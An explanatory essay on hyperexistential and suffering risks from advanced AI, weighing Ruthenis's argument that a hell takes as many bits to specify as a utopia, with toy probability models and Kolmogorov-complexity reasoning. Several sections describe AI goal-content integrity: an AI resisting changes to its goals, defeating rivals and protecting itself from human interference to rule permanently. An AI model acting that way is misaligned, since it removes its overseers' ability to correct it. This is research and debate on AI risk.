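# Hyperexistential risk: whether solving AI alignment makes a future of astronomical suffering more or less likely

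## What counts as a hell, and how it differs from extinction

Hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than everyone's death. The standard example is a future in which an artificial intelligence far more capable than humanity fills space with suffering minds, with nobody left who could stop it. Most research on the dangers of advanced AI deals with human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. A much smaller literature deals with hells like this one, and many of its contributors give special weight to preventing suffering. This literature is in tension with the rest of the field because solving alignment, the main goal of AI safety researchers, might prevent such futures but might also make them possible.

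That skill is AI alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Alignment counts as solved here when designers can choose a goal and reliably install it. The goals that matter most are final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the end point as the conversion of all matter in the solar system into paperclips. That would include the matter in human bodies, so the AI would kill everyone even if it hated no one.

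Suppose designers learn to give an AI a much better goal, such as the flourishing of every being that can feel. Someone could use the same tools to give it a monstrous goal, and a mistake in using them might have a similar result. With weak tools, no one could deliberately bring about either future. One argument holds that a hell takes about as many bits of information to specify as a utopia, so both become achievable at roughly the same point. The worry about dual use doesn't depend on this argument. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* concludes that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale.

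### Why an AI could have almost any goal, and keep it

The puzzle assumes that a very intelligent system could have a terrible goal. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and a planner can apply that skill to any end. On this view, we shouldn't rely on a mind clever enough to run a galaxy to see that torture is wrong.

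He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also doesn't rule out objective moral truths. Even if a fully rational agent would grasp such truths and act on them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to do so. Human cases are weak evidence for the same view. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* lists a few gifted scientists who did appalling things, including the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with letter bombs, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners.

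*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects Bostrom's thesis and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that intelligence evolved because it helped organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and intelligence therefore comes with values built in. This may well be right about animals, but it concerns which minds are likely, while Bostrom's thesis concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not mean it would be easy to give a superintelligent system a goal of one's choice. The objection is also less of a reason to dismiss hells than to dismiss the paperclip scenario. Evolution gave humans cruelty and a taste for revenge as well as compassion, so having evolved values does not by itself make a mind safe.

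A goal may also be hard to remove once installed. An agent achieves more of its present goal if its future versions still pursue that goal, so it has a reason to resist changes. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. He names exceptions here too, such as an agent that alters its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner in a bargain. DiGiovanni concludes from the general tendency that the first AI able to both defeat its rivals and protect its goals from human interference might begin a "persistent state", a condition of the world that lasts for a very long time once entered. Software can copy itself along with its goals, so its rule could avoid the disruption that follows when a human tyrant dies and the successors quarrel.

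The stakes also depend on how large the future could be. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity might eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. Nearly all of those minds would be digital, and philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer. If they could, the misery of even a tiny fraction of them would outweigh all the suffering in Earth's history.

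### The risk terms

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the oldest of the terms. Bostrom introduced it in *Existential Risks* (2002) for outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the definition includes curtailed potential, an existential catastrophe can leave billions of people alive. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) lists three classes besides extinction: permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches its technological limits; flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches them in a way that wastes nearly all the value it could have had; and subsequent ruination, in which a good start is later ruined.

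In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor objected to this breadth because the definition puts a universe full of agony in the same class as an empty one, although many moral views regard the agony as far worse. They proposed a separate category of suffering risks, or s-risks, which they first defined as events that would bring about suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than has existed on Earth so far. Even a mostly splendid future can meet this definition, because only the amount of suffering counts.

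Sotala and Gloor kept the test but required the suffering to be severe, and they sorted the outcomes by how far the suffering dominates. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, some fraction of the population at some time suffers hellishly, and the population is so large that this fraction's suffering exceeds all the suffering there has ever been on Earth. In a *net suffering outcome*, people whose lives are mostly suffering outnumber, at some time, those whose lives are mostly happy. A *pan-generational net suffering outcome* has the same imbalance across everybody who will ever live. The two net outcomes are based on a score of +1 for a mostly happy life, -1 for a mostly unhappy one, and 0 for nonexistence. This is crude, since a life with slightly more pain than pleasure scores the same as a lifetime of torture, but it shows that the period counted matters. A dreadful million years before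 a much longer golden age is a net suffering outcome but need not be a pan-generational one, and a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept it for the sake of what follows.

The Center on Long-Term Risk later changed its definition. The version in its essay, as last edited in August 2019, requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering, counting only suffering that people today could influence. Gloor and his colleagues made the change for two reasons. First, under the old wording an event could qualify as an s-risk and still be too small, by cosmic standards, to be a priority even for people who care only about suffering, and this made s-risks in general look unimportant. Second, the old wording covered a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants occasionally have headaches. Readers took the label to imply that someone ought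 to prevent such a future, which the term's inventors had never meant, and many found that off-putting. A drawback of the new definition is that two people who agree on every detail of an event can still classify it differently if they have different expectations about the rest of the future.

Hyperexistential risk is defined by a different comparison. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on the alignment wiki Arbital, the early AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines it as the risk of an AI producing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The quick deaths add little suffering, and the paperclips use up the space and matter from which somebody might later have made something good, so the resulting future is worth nothing. This assumes that making the paperclips hurts no one, which need not be true. A hyperexistential outcome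 must be worse than a future worth nothing, whereas an s-risk need not be.

In a July 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom spoke of a "hyper existential catastrophe", meaning some sort of hell. He raised it as an exception to his rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. If hells were a serious possibility, he said, one might accept slightly more existential risk to make them less likely. The EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* lists Bostrom's phrase as a synonym for its title, which it uses to mean a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential and also creates negative value on an astronomical scale.

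Writers disagree about how s-risks and existential risks overlap. LessWrong's *Risks of astronomical suffering* treats s-risks as a kind of existential risk because they curtail humanity's potential. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 talk *S-risks* presents them as the worst existential risks, with the largest possible scope and severity, though the speaker promises to qualify that. The 2016 essay allows for s-risks that are not existential risks. Much of the disagreement depends on what "potential" means. Someone who thinks a future is only worth having if it is free of severe suffering will see every s-risk as a loss of potential. The definition of existential catastrophe is also disputed. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, surveys rival definitions, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value.

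### How much happiness outweighs suffering

The idea that something could be worse than extinction extends the idea of a fate worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illness, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than dying. Sotala and Gloor note that the patients were imagining these conditions, but some countries permit euthanasia and some patients choose it. Extending the idea from a person to a civilisation is harder to justify. A patient can decide for herself, but a civilisation would include some people who wanted to go on and others who begged for an end, so calling its fate worse than extinction requires some way of adding up their lives.

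Adding up the happiness and suffering in a world requires what the Center on Long-Term Risk essay calls a normative exchange rate, the number of units of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering. If this rate is *r*, a world with total happiness *H* and total suffering *S* has the value *H* - *rS*. If extinction has a value of zero, the world is worse than extinction exactly when *H*/*S* is smaller than *r*. Setting extinction at zero leaves out the wrong done to those who die, which is large by any ordinary standard but tiny compared with what is at stake for cosmic populations.

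Classical utilitarians set *r* at 1. People with suffering-focused views set it higher, and some refuse to set it at all. Negative utilitarians, in DiGiovanni's account, give some forms of suffering absolute priority, so that no amount of happiness makes up for them. Another view, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets on all the possible futures, which is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds one's exchange rate. Some prominent effective altruists privately put that ratio at a million to one, according to Althaus and Gloor, who think the figure is much too high.

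Classifying worlds as hells or utopias requires a standard. Let the value function *V* score possible worlds by how good they are according to human values. A utopia is a world close to the maximum of *V*. A hell is a world that *V* ranks below quick extinction because of the suffering in it. Under any such *V*, either enough good can outweigh suffering, at some rate, or no amount can, and people disagree about which is right.

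### Four test cases

| Future | Existential risk? | S-risk, first wording | S-risk, later wording | A hell if *r* = 1? | A hell if *r* = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 unhappy beings among 10^35 happy ones | No | Yes | Depends on expected suffering | No | No |
| Galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches | No | Yes, read literally | No | No | No |
| Permanent tyranny, most lives barely worth living | Yes | Only if it spreads through space | Depends on its size and on expected suffering | No | Yes |
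| Cosmos of tormented minds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 10^25 unhappy beings come from the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, which uses them as an example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk. On the estimate above, they would fill one star system while ten billion others did well. In a world of eight billion people, the same proportion would be less than one miserable person. If every life counts for one unit, *H*/*S* is 10^10, so even someone who gives suffering a million times the weight of happiness would prefer this future to extinction. It is a hell only for someone who gives suffering more than ten billion times the weight of happiness, or who refuses to trade one against the other. The example stayed in the essay when the definition of s-risk changed, but it meets the later definition only if we assume that expected suffering is not already far greater. For anyone who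 expects 10^30 unhappy beings anyway, another 10^25 would add only 0.001%.

The first wording covered the utopia because headaches across a galaxy could add up to more pain than Earth has known. The 2017 definition already excludes it with the word "severe". Only someone who holds that no amount of joy makes up for a headache could count the utopia as a hell.

The tyranny is an existential catastrophe. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* lists permanent global totalitarianism alongside extinction, and Bostrom's scheme would class it as stagnation or flawed realisation, depending on how far technology had come. Reasonable people disagree about whether it is also a hell, because the answer depends on *r*. Suppose a typical subject's life contains 51 units of happiness and 49 of suffering. A classical utilitarian scores the life at +2, prefers the tyranny to extinction, and thinks more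 subjects make it better. Someone who counts suffering double scores the same life at 51 - 98 = -47 and thinks more subjects make it worse. The two agree on all the facts, including what each subject feels. The suffering-focused utilitarian might fairly answer that such a life was never worth living, because calling it "barely worth living" already assumes an exchange rate. Someone who accepts both the Asymmetry and the classical score would say that creating these lives adds nothing good but doesn't make the world worse than extinction.

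The disagreement disappears in the case of the tormented minds. They have no happiness, so *H* is zero and every positive value of *r* gives the same answer. The only thing left to dispute about this kind of hell is how likely it is.

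## The argument from the number of bits

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, argued in December 2022 that nobody is likely to build a hell like this by accident. The argument appears near the start of *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, where Ruthenis presents it as the one good thing about the technical problem of alignment. An exfohazard is information that leads to bad outcomes if a large fraction of society knows it, and most of the essay is about which people should learn what alignment tools could do. The argument about bits applies only to suffering maximisers, meaning AIs whose goals are best met by creating as much suffering as possible. It doesn't cover AIs that cause suffering as a by-product of some other goal.

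### The premises and what follows from them

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each answer halves the number of remaining possibilities, so twenty answers can pick out one item from about a million. Ruthenis applies this to goals:

1. Aligning an AI means encoding preferences into it, bit by bit.
2. The strength of alignment tools is the number of bits they can encode. The training methods of 2022 more or less picked an AI's preferences at random. Perfect tools for reading and editing a network's internal workings would allow any number of bits. The tools people actually end up with will fall somewhere in between.
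3. A request for a perfect world takes many thousands of bits.
4. A request for a hell is the same request with the sign reversed, so it takes about as many bits.
5. An AI that receives far too few bits has near-random preferences, and it kills everyone quickly and painlessly.

Ruthenis also relies on the orthogonality thesis, which is why the same tools could serve either request.

Let *B* be the strength of the tools, and let *K* be the number of bits in the shortest complete specification of a goal. If *K* is about the same for a utopia and a hell, people who can build a hell can almost certainly build a utopia too. People who can't build a utopia probably can't come close to a hell either, and will likely go extinct. To build a hell by mistake, they would need tools that got almost everything about human values into the machine but still failed to get them right. Ruthenis calls this vanishingly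 unlikely because it can only happen in a very narrow range of *B*.

The argument is much less reassuring about strong tools. Once *B* exceeds *K*, the limits of the technology no longer prevent a hell, and the outcome depends on whoever uses the tools. Ruthenis imagines a moment when one person or a small group decides the future of the universe, and fears that most candidates would decide badly.

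Ruthenis doesn't say how narrow the dangerous range is, but a simple model gives some idea. Suppose the tools install *B* bits of a *K*-bit goal correctly and chance settles the rest. The AI then gets the whole goal with probability 2^-(*K* - *B*), which is 1 in 1,024 if the tools fall ten bits short and about 1 in 10^30 if they fall 100 bits short. For a goal of 10,000 bits, nearly all of the rise in probability from near zero to one therefore happens over the last 1% of the bits. An AI with purely random preferences would have a 1 in 2^10,000 chance of getting any particular goal of that length, and 2^10,000 has more than 3,000 digits.

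This model exaggerates the precision required, since many details of a hell could vary without making it less hellish. If 2^500 versions qualify, hitting one of them takes 9,500 bits instead of 10,000. This lowers the threshold but leaves the transition just as sharp. The threshold could also fall further for hells than for utopias, which would make premise 4 false.

### Three ranges of tool strength

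The overall probability of a hell is a sum over three ranges of *B*:

P(hell) = P(*B* well below *K*) × *h*₁ + P(*B* close to *K*) × *h*₂ + P(*B* above *K*) × *h*₃

Here *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ are the probabilities of a hell if the tools fall in each range. The equation only divides the possibilities into three groups that don't overlap, so it holds even if Ruthenis's premises are false. The premises are used to estimate its terms. If near-random goals lead to quick extinction, *h*₁ is close to zero. If the range close to *K* is narrow, the middle term is small even when *h*₂ is fairly large. If both are true, most of the risk is in the last term, where *h*₃ depends on what people want.

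These numbers are illustrative. Suppose *K* is 10,000 bits and *B* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 20,000. Suppose also that the dangerous range is the 100 bits just below *K*, and that there is a 1% chance of a hell if *B* falls within it. *B* has a 100/20,000 = 0.5% chance of falling in that range, so the probability of an accidental hell is 0.5% × 1% = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. *B* exceeds *K* half the time. If 2% of those who control strong tools would choose a hell, the probability of a deliberate hell is 50% × 2% = 1%, which is 200 times the probability of an accidental one.

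The next table changes the inputs, and all other values stay as they were.

| Change to the example | Accidental hell | Deliberate hell | Deliberate divided by accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005% | 1% | 200 |
| *K* is 15,000 bits | 0.005% | 0.5% | 100 |
| Dangerous range is 1,000 bits wide | 0.05% | 1% | 20 |
| Dangerous range is 1,000 bits wide, with a 10% chance of a hell inside it | 0.5% | 1% | 2 |
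| Near-random goals produce a hell 0.1% of the time | 0.055% | 1% | 18 |
| Users of strong tools produce a hell by mistake 0.1% of the time | 0.055% | 1% | 18 |
| Only 0.01% of those in control would choose a hell | 0.005% | 0.005% | 1 |

The size of *K* affects the result mainly through the probability that the tools exceed it. The width of the dangerous range and the chance of a hell inside it matter much more. Only their product counts, so making the range ten times as wide has the same effect as making a hell within it ten times as likely. The deliberate term is proportional to the share of people who would choose a hell. The factor of 200 is no more reliable than the 2%, which is a guess.

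Ruthenis's argument covers people who fail because their tools are too weak, but it puts no limit on how often people with strong tools will make mistakes. A team whose tools can carry all 10,000 bits can still put in the wrong ones, for instance by reversing a sign. In the example, one such mistake in a thousand attempts adds a 0.05% risk, ten times the risk from the dangerous range.

Treating *B* as a random draw is also questionable, because people choose when to build a powerful AI and have some idea of how good their tools are. A careful group would wait until *B* was comfortably above *K*, which would make the dangerous range even less of a worry. A group in a race might start as soon as its tools looked barely adequate. *B* would then tend to be close to *K*, and could easily fall in the dangerous range even though that range spans few bits. If *B* had a 50% chance of falling in that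 range and a 25% chance of exceeding *K*, accidental and deliberate hells would each have a probability of 0.5%.

### If roughly right values are enough to survive

Ruthenis later qualified the argument in a reply to the LessWrong question *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* The asker wondered why so few people prioritize s-risks, and put the probability of one occurring by shortly after superintelligence arrives at between 0.1% and 10%. Ruthenis repeated the argument about bits but added that it assumes the least forgiving model of alignment, in which an AI with roughly right values still kills everyone.

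Many researchers reject that model. Ruthenis mentions supporters of shard theory, which explains an agent's values as a collection of separate influences that training has reinforced. These supporters expect rough alignment to be enough to prevent extinction. Ruthenis thinks they should therefore assign a hell a non-negligible probability, but they don't seem worried, so something else in their models must explain why.

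A more optimistic view of alignment can imply a higher chance of an accidental hell. This seems odd, but an AI with 6,000 of the 10,000 bits might care about keeping people alive without caring properly about what their lives are like. On the least forgiving model, that AI kills everyone. On a more forgiving one, it leaves them alive, and the dangerous range could be thousands of bits wide. If the range is 4,000 bits wide and the chance of a hell inside it is still 1%, the overall chance of an accidental hell is 0.2%, forty times the original figure.

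The optimists could answer that the 1% should fall as the range widens, because most ways of getting values partly right might lead to a dull or wasteful future and very few to a hell. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* notes that, at a shooting range, it's much easier to avoid killing the people next to you than to hit the centre of the target. This comparison supports the optimists' answer, although its purpose was to show that work on s-risks is tractable. If the chance of a hell in the 4,000-bit range were 0.01%, the overall chance of accidental hell would be 0.002%, less than in the original example. Whether a forgiving world is more dangerous therefore depends on what partly right values usually lead to, which can't be determined by counting bits.

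*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, published by Ruthenis in May 2023, defends the underlying model. Ruthenis attributes this view to Yudkowsky and two other alignment researchers, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, but warns that they may disagree with the framing. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the staff of the major AI companies don't share the view. Ruthenis traces the disagreement to a belief that general intelligence is all or nothing. In this view, once a system has it, its abilities rise sharply and its internal workings change, so safety methods that worked on weaker systems fail and nobody gets a second try. Ruthenis compares this to Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory, which a system either has or lacks.

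Several people who commented on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* rejected the comparison with Turing completeness, because very simple machines are Turing complete and engineers have combined general-purpose computers with planning algorithms for decades without any sudden leap in intelligence. Ruthenis replied that Turing completeness is only a prerequisite, and that the leap comes from an algorithm that can plan with any new concept the system forms. Another commenter suggested that steady progress could look like a threshold. The sum of the series *a* + *ar* + *ar*² + ... is 2*a* when *r* is 0.5, 5*a* when *r* is 0.8 and 10*a* when *r* is 0.9, and it grows without limit as *r* approaches 1, even if *r* rises steadily. This shows that a sharp rise in ability needn't come from an all-or-nothing property, but not that the rise would be any less dangerous. The least forgiving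 model would be wrong only if designers had enough time during the rise to find and correct their errors.

Yudkowsky's own standard for success complicates the three-range picture. In *AGI Ruin*, he says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one crucial feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He calls alignment lethally difficult by this standard, not by that of perfect or provable alignment. He thinks current methods aren't on course to achieve even this, but it is a far more modest target than a utopia and might take far fewer bits. There may then be two thresholds, one for survival and a higher one for a utopia, with a range between them that the original argument leaves out.

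Ruthenis discusses a version of this gap using the term "strawberry alignment", the ability to make an AI do one limited thing, such as producing a single strawberry, without killing everybody. Some people hope to use such an AI to halt dangerous AI research worldwide, so that humanity can spend perhaps a century working out what it wants. Ruthenis doubts that the gap exists, arguing that making a strawberry without killing anyone already draws on so much of human values that the tools for aligning an AI to do it could probably also align one to create a utopia.

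But if the gap does exist, Ruthenis puts the probability that it leads to a permanent dystopia at more than 90%. The AI couldn't tell a hell from a utopia, so the choice would fall to humanity as a whole, after a century in which drone swarms might have crushed every rebellion and trillions of simulated people might have worked as cheap labour. Ruthenis considers this worse than extinction. Suppose, again for illustration, that the gap ran from 5,000 to 10,000 bits. It would add 25% × 90% = 22.5% to the probability of a hell, more than twenty times the deliberate term. The 90% is a guess about politics and has little to do with how many bits a hell requires, so the result need not be accurate. But it shows how much of the reassurance depends on assuming that there is no useful level of control between none and full control.

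A commenter asked Ruthenis why humanity couldn't spend the century in open dialogue that respected truth and individual agency. Ruthenis replied that someone would have to protect this dialogue from people who only want power, and that an AI that understood truth and agency well enough to protect it could just build the utopia. The commenter accepted this, perhaps too quickly. The reply works only if protecting an honest debate takes nearly as many bits as specifying an ideal world, and anyone who believes in the gap will deny that.

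### Information about values and control over goals

The idea of encoding preferences bit by bit combines two tasks that may have little to do with each other. The first is collecting information about human values, which is easy. A camera pointed at almost any street records some, and the internet contains an enormous amount. The second is making this information determine what an AI tries to achieve, and collecting more facts about people doesn't provide a way to do that.

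Yudkowsky thinks it is hard to make a powerful AI bring about any chosen final state of the world, even one that is simple to describe. A universe full of paperclips takes far fewer bits to describe than a utopia, but a designer who can't install goals at all couldn't give an AI either goal. If he is right, the many thousands of bits in human values aren't the main reason alignment is hard.

One defence removes the problem by defining a bit of information as whatever lets someone cut a set of possibilities in half. By that definition, a designer who can't use a fact to narrow down an AI's possible goals doesn't really have that bit. But in information theory, a channel's capacity limits how many different messages it can carry, and doesn't guarantee that the recipient will understand them. If two people have no common language, a better telephone line won't help them understand each other.

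Defining *B* as the number of bits that the tools can reliably install, rather than the number that designers know, avoids the confusion and makes the three-range sum sound. But this definition gives no reason to think that *B* will grow smoothly from zero to 20,000, as it does in the example. Discoveries aren't interchangeable the way bits are, so several partial insights into how to install goals may not add up to even a small part of a solution. There might be a long period in which nobody can reliably install any goal, followed by a breakthrough that lets designers install almost any goal.

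A jump in *B* from near zero to far above *K* would undermine the premise that alignment proceeds bit by bit, but it would strengthen both conclusions. *B* would hardly ever stop in the dangerous range, so hells caused by weak tools would become even less likely. The jump would also give somebody the power to choose almost any future, with little warning. People with strong tools could still make mistakes.

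An AI's own knowledge could make the jump easier. A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* argues that a general AI will work from concepts it has already learned, not an explicit mathematical formula for its goal. These concepts can represent human values or any other goal that people can express in ordinary language. Designers would then only need to pick out the right concept. A 100-character sentence could be enough, because the AI already has the rest of the description. At eight bits per character, that sentence takes up 800 bits. With *K* at 800 in the example, the tools would exceed it 96% of the time, and the chance of deliberate hell would rise from 1% to 1.92%. This assumes that designers can make the AI pursue the chosen concept, but an AI can understand a request without being motivated to carry it out.

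Information could also shape an AI's goals without giving anyone control over them. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay pointed out that an AI trained on human writing might pick up human values, which researchers call alignment by default. Ruthenis agreed that the essay should have mentioned this, but noted that even the post that introduced the idea put its chances at only about 10%. The commenter thought that was too pessimistic, since an AI might become partly aligned and designers could then add safeguards, such as limits on how much it may change the world.

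If alignment happened by default, weak tools for aiming an AI would not imply random goals. *B* could be close to zero, meaning that nobody could aim the AI at a goal of their choice, and the AI might still have fairly good goals. While that lasted, a person who wanted a hell could not direct the AI to create one. But designers would also have no reliable way to correct whatever the AI had learned wrongly, including any human cruelty.

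## Whether a hell takes as much information to specify as a utopia

Ruthenis argues that a hell takes about as many bits to specify as a utopia because a request for a hell is a request for a utopia with the sign flipped. A version of this can be proved in a few lines using the standard definition of description length. But the proof covers only the worst possible world, and a world much better than that could still be a hell.

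### What the sign flip proves

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The first million binary digits of pi look patternless, but a program of a few thousand bits can calculate them, so their complexity is low. A record of a million coin flips looks similar, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can output it, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a million such records have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the record itself.

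These examples are strings, but a goal is a rule. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives a version of the definition for functions, including real-valued functions, for which a program only has to approximate each value to any requested precision. This version applies to *V* if some program can compute it.

Suppose somebody has the shortest program for *V*, which is *K*(*V*) bits long. Add an instruction at the end that multiplies the score by -1, and the program now computes -*V*. If the extra instruction takes *c* bits, then

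*K*(-*V*) ≤ *K*(*V*) + *c*

Flipping the sign twice restores *V*, so the same trick shows that *K*(*V*) ≤ *K*(-*V*) + *c*. The two complexities therefore differ by *c* bits at most. In most programming languages a minus sign is a single character, or eight bits. Even a clumsy method that took 100 bits would add only 1% to a goal of 10,000 bits. (Once *V* is inside a machine, those few bits are all that separate it from -*V*, which is why Arbital suggests never representing human values in full.)

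The number of bits depends on the programming language. By the invariance theorem, switching languages changes complexity by at most a fixed amount that is the same for every object, but that amount can be enormous. The AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that someone could invent a language in which a favoured object is the single symbol 0. The description of human values therefore has no absolute length. The bound on -*V* depends less on the language, because it holds with a small *c* in any language that has a short way to write a minus sign.

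An AI that maximises *V* aims for the best possible world, and one that maximises -*V* aims for the worst. The two goals are about equally hard to specify, but Ruthenis's argument requires more than this. A hell only has to be worse than extinction, and -*V* is just one of the goals that lead to one, so the argument depends on the length of the simplest goal that produces any hell. Flipping the sign of *V* shows that this length can't be much larger than *K*(*V*). The reassuring half of the argument assumes that tools too weak for a utopia are also too weak for a hell, which requires a lower bound on the length, and the sign flip doesn't provide one.

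Armstrong and Mindermann applied the same symmetry to an AI that watches a person's behaviour to work out what the person wants. The AI has to divide the behaviour into a reward function, which represents the person's wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Someone who wants *R* and plans sensibly behaves exactly like someone who wants -*R* and plans so perversely that every action works against it. In any reasonable language, the two explanations are about equally complex, so the AI can't tell which is right, even with unlimited observation and a preference for simple explanations. It might choose neither, because there are even simpler explanations, such as a person who wants nothing and acts out a fixed routine. Humans dismiss both the perverse planner and the fixed routine because they share assumptions about what sane behaviour looks like. An AI would need to get those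 assumptions from somewhere other than the behaviour.

### Why a hell might be much simpler

A utopia has to meet many conditions at once. People in it presumably need freedom, company, variety and something worth doing, and leaving out any one of these might spoil the rest. *But exactly how complex and fragile*, an EA Forum post, questions this view, which it describes as the traditional argument for why alignment is hard. According to that argument, people struggle to write down the future they want, and most futures that match a slightly wrong description would be worthless. A hell needs only minds and severe pain. It also isn't fragile in the same way, since people in agony would still suffer in beautiful surroundings.

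Lukas Gloor, who helped introduce the term s-risk, suspects that more bad things fit into a dystopia than good things into a utopia. Many people value freedom, autonomy and some contact with reality, and the opposites of these are easier to implement and combine. A dystopia can be repetitive, solitary and without choices all at once, whereas the good features of a utopia often conflict with each other. Giving people more freedom, for instance, gives them more opportunities to hurt each other.

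Suppose, as a toy example, that a utopia has to meet 20 conditions, a hell has to meet only two, and each condition takes 500 bits to specify. The utopia then takes 10,000 bits and the hell 1,000. With tools that can install between 1,000 and 10,000 bits, a malicious group could build the hell it wanted, but a well-meaning group could not build a utopia.

If *B* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 20,000, as in the earlier example, it has a 45% chance of falling in this gap. Ruthenis expects that people who can build a hell can almost always build a utopia too. Here that is true only 53% of the time, because the tools have a 95% chance of reaching the 1,000 bits needed for a hell and a 50% chance of reaching the 10,000 bits needed for a utopia. If 2% of those in control would choose a hell, the probability of a deliberate one is 1.9%, compared with 1% if a hell also took 10,000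 bits.

The weakest part of the example is its assumption that every condition takes the same number of bits. A utopia also has to contain minds, and its specification has to identify severe pain to exclude it, so both futures need the same two concepts. Philosophers still disagree about what a mind is, and a precise definition of pain might be very long. If the two concepts take 50,000 bits each and the other 18 conditions still take 500 each, a hell takes 100,000 bits and a utopia takes 109,000. The gap is still 9,000 bits, but it is now small compared with the total. Someone who thinks consciousness is the hard part to specify can therefore accept the objection and keep most of Ruthenis's conclusion.

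A utopia might also have a shorter specification than a list of its features. Ruthenis thinks that people could tell a well-aligned AI to build one, and that it would either interpret the request correctly or help them work out what they meant. If a goal that points to whatever people would want after careful thought takes 2,000 bits, the gap between hell and utopia shrinks from 9,000 bits to 1,000. The same shortcut does little to shorten the specification of a hell, because its list had only two items.

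The table compares these cases. In each row, *B* is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to twice the length of the utopia.

| Assumption | Bits for a hell | Bits for a utopia | Chance that *B* falls in the gap | Chance that tools good enough for a hell are good enough for a utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% | 100% |
| Two conditions against 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 45% | 53% |
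| Minds and pain cost 50,000 bits each | 100,000 | 109,000 | 4% | 92% |
| A utopia needs only a pointer to what people would want | 1,000 | 2,000 | 25% | 67% |

### What a random draw would find

None of this makes it likely that an AI will produce a hell by chance. If every bit of its goal were set at random, the probability of getting the 1,000-bit hell would be 2^-1,000, or about 1 in 10^301. The 10,000-bit utopia would be 2^9,000 times less likely.

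The asymmetry therefore matters only if something steers the AI toward minds and pain. That influence would have to supply nearly all 1,000 bits, because chance can fill in only the last few. A sadist with good tools could supply them deliberately. Training could supply some unintentionally, because developers train AI systems on text about people and reward them for responding to what people want and feel. Those same bits would make up at most a tenth of what the utopia needs.

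A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of AI hell gives a separate reason to think that near-random goals won't lead to one. A powerful AI pushes the world toward whatever scores highest on its goal. Humans are one of a vast number of possible arrangements of atoms, so unless the goal refers to them specifically, something else will almost always serve it better. For example, an AI whose goal is to maximise the sound of laughter would do better to fill the available space with loudspeakers than with living people, who take more resources and laugh less reliably. The commenter expects this to be true even of AIs whose designers have tried to partly align them, because an AI's values can shift a lot before it becomes a coherent agent.

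If this is right, it rules out mild dystopias as well as extreme ones, because both have to keep their victims alive. That is a stronger claim than the calculation about random bits supports, since the calculation concerns only one particular hell. But the argument is about humans, and a hell needs only minds that can suffer. An AI with no use for people might have a use for other kinds of minds. The argument is also weaker if an AI cares about humans specifically. The commenter concedes that progress in alignment makes a weak dystopia more likely for this reason, but expects many attempts to instil such care to fail when an AI optimises hard for the result.

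### How many bits human values might take

The 10,000 bits in the example is a round number chosen for convenience. Nobody can calculate the real one, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. Any working specification of *V* would set an upper limit on *K*(*V*), but lower limits are much harder to prove. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that, for any consistent set of axioms, no lower limit above a certain level can be proved from them for the complexity of any particular object. We therefore probably can't prove that even the simplest hell is very complicated, and have to rely on indirect evidence.

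*Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a LessWrong essay, roughly estimates that specifying human values takes at most about 10 gigabytes. That is the combined size of the genomes of humans and of enough crops to feed them, some basic chemistry, and data about the Earth. With unlimited computing power, someone could use this information to simulate whole societies and study what their members value. History and social context would add more, but much of the genome has nothing to do with values, so the limit might be ten or a hundred times too high.

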